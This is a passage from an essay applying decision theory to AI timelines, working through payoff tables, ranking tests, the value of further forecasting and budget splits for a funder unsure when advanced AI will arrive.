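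The break-even probability for the next person depends on what everyone else is working on. With the diminishing returns assumed in the previous section, if 70% of the field works on early arrival, a newcomer should join them only if she thinks its probability is above 60%. If 30% does, the threshold falls to 40%. Someone who puts early arrival at 50% would therefore join in the second case but not the first, even though her view of AI is the same in both. So for someone choosing a career, a survey of what others are working on may be more useful than another timelines model.

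The best overall split also depends on leverage, meaning how much good a given amount of effort does in each case. At Ord's 20% probability of early arrival and with equal leverage, the previous section's formula assigns 6% of the field's effort to early arrival. If effort on early arrival does three times as much good as effort on later arrival, that share rises to 36%. Ord's advice to give early arrival a larger share of effort than its probability therefore relies on leverage as well as on doubt about the date.

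### When a ranking is enough

A planner needs no probabilities if one plan is at least as good as the others in every future. Otherwise, she may only need to rank the futures by likelihood, without giving numbers. With two futures, this means saying whether p, the probability of Early, is above or below 0.5. If the funder thinks Late is likelier than Early, p is below 0.5, and with the original payoffs she should choose Build. With the tripled payoffs, the ranking doesn't help, because both boundaries are below 0.5 and p could be on either side of each.

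With more futures, there is a simple test. Suppose the funder divides Late into Middle (five to fifteen years) and Far (after that), with these payoffs:

| Plan | Early | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Build | 2 | 11 | 17 |

If she ranks Middle as most likely, then Far, then Early, she adds up Build's leads over Hedge in that order. The leads are 5, 13 and −6, so the running totals are 5, 18 and 12. Because all three totals are positive, Build has the higher expected payoff under every prior that fits her ranking. The test works because any such prior is a weighted average of three simple ones: certainty of Middle, an even chance of Middle or Far, and an equal chance of all three. Build also passes this test against Sprint.

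If she ranks Early second instead of last, Build's running totals against Hedge are 5, −1 and 12, and the negative total means the ranking doesn't settle the choice. If Middle and Early each had a 50% chance, Hedge would have an expected payoff of 7 and Build 6.5. The only other thing she needs to know is how much less likely Far is than the other two.

### What another forecast is worth

More forecasting is worth paying for only if it could change the plan. If the funder could learn for certain when AI will arrive, she would choose Sprint in Early and get 10, or Build in Late and get 14. At a 20% chance of Early, that averages 13.2, compared with 11.6 from Build alone, so a perfect forecast would be worth 1.6 points to her, and no real forecast could be worth more. At 60%, where her choice is hardest, that limit rises to 4.8 points.

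Real forecasts are usually worth much less. Suppose a study would move her from 20% to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. She would choose Build either way, so the study is worth nothing to her. But suppose she starts at 55% and a study would move her to 35% or 75%, again with equal chances. At 35% she would choose Build and expect 9.8, and at 75% she would choose Sprint and expect 7.5. The average is 8.65, up from 7.4 without the study. If her payoffs are proportional to what she spends, she could give up as much as 14% of her budget for the study.

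In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore asked for plans that suit any timeline and suggested that some people would have done better to know "90% less" of the discussion. This is right for people whose plan would stay the same, but wrong for someone close to a boundary, whose next step depends on the timeline. Lifland made a related point about the gap between his timelines and Kokotajlo's. In a comment on Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he observed that medians of one day and ten days would have very similar implications for what to do, despite the tenfold difference.

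The funder should also ask which question is worth studying. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. A study that determined its value could move almost anyone across a boundary. The August update reduces the model's dependence on it by adding forecasts based on programmers' speed-up and on company revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

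Some disagreements will probably remain after more research. Writing for AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that the biggest reason he and Kokotajlo differ, apart from their explicit inputs, is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents will improve. Nobody knows what study could settle that before we see how quickly the agents do improve.

### When you can't say which side you are on

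If the funder's range is narrow, it hardly matters that it includes a boundary. Near the boundary at 0.6, choosing wrongly between Build and Hedge loses 15 points times the probability's distance from 0.6. If she is sure the probability is between 0.55 and 0.65, she loses at most 0.75 points by choosing wrongly. She can choose whichever plan is easier to carry out, and should not spend much on forecasting.

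A range from 0.2 to 0.8 is more serious, because a mistake at either end loses several points. She may be able to move the boundary by changing the plan. Suppose she can keep a small emergency reserve within Build, which raises its Early payoff from 2 to 5 and lowers its Late payoff from 14 to 13. The new version beats the old one when the probability of Early is above 25%, and it beats both Hedge and Sprint up to 72%. A trustee who puts Early at 20% would lose only 0.2 points by accepting the new version, and one who puts it at 70% would prefer it to every plan in the original table. The two could fund it together without settling their argument about timelines.

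If she finds no such improvement, she can divide the budget. Putting 40% into Hedge and 60% into Build keeps her expected payoff within 2.4 points of the best plan's for any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Under maxmin expected utility, she would instead put 80% into Hedge, which guarantees 6.8 but could leave her 4.8 points short of the best plan. To choose between these splits, she has to decide whether she minds a low payoff more than a missed opportunity, which she can't learn from a better forecast.
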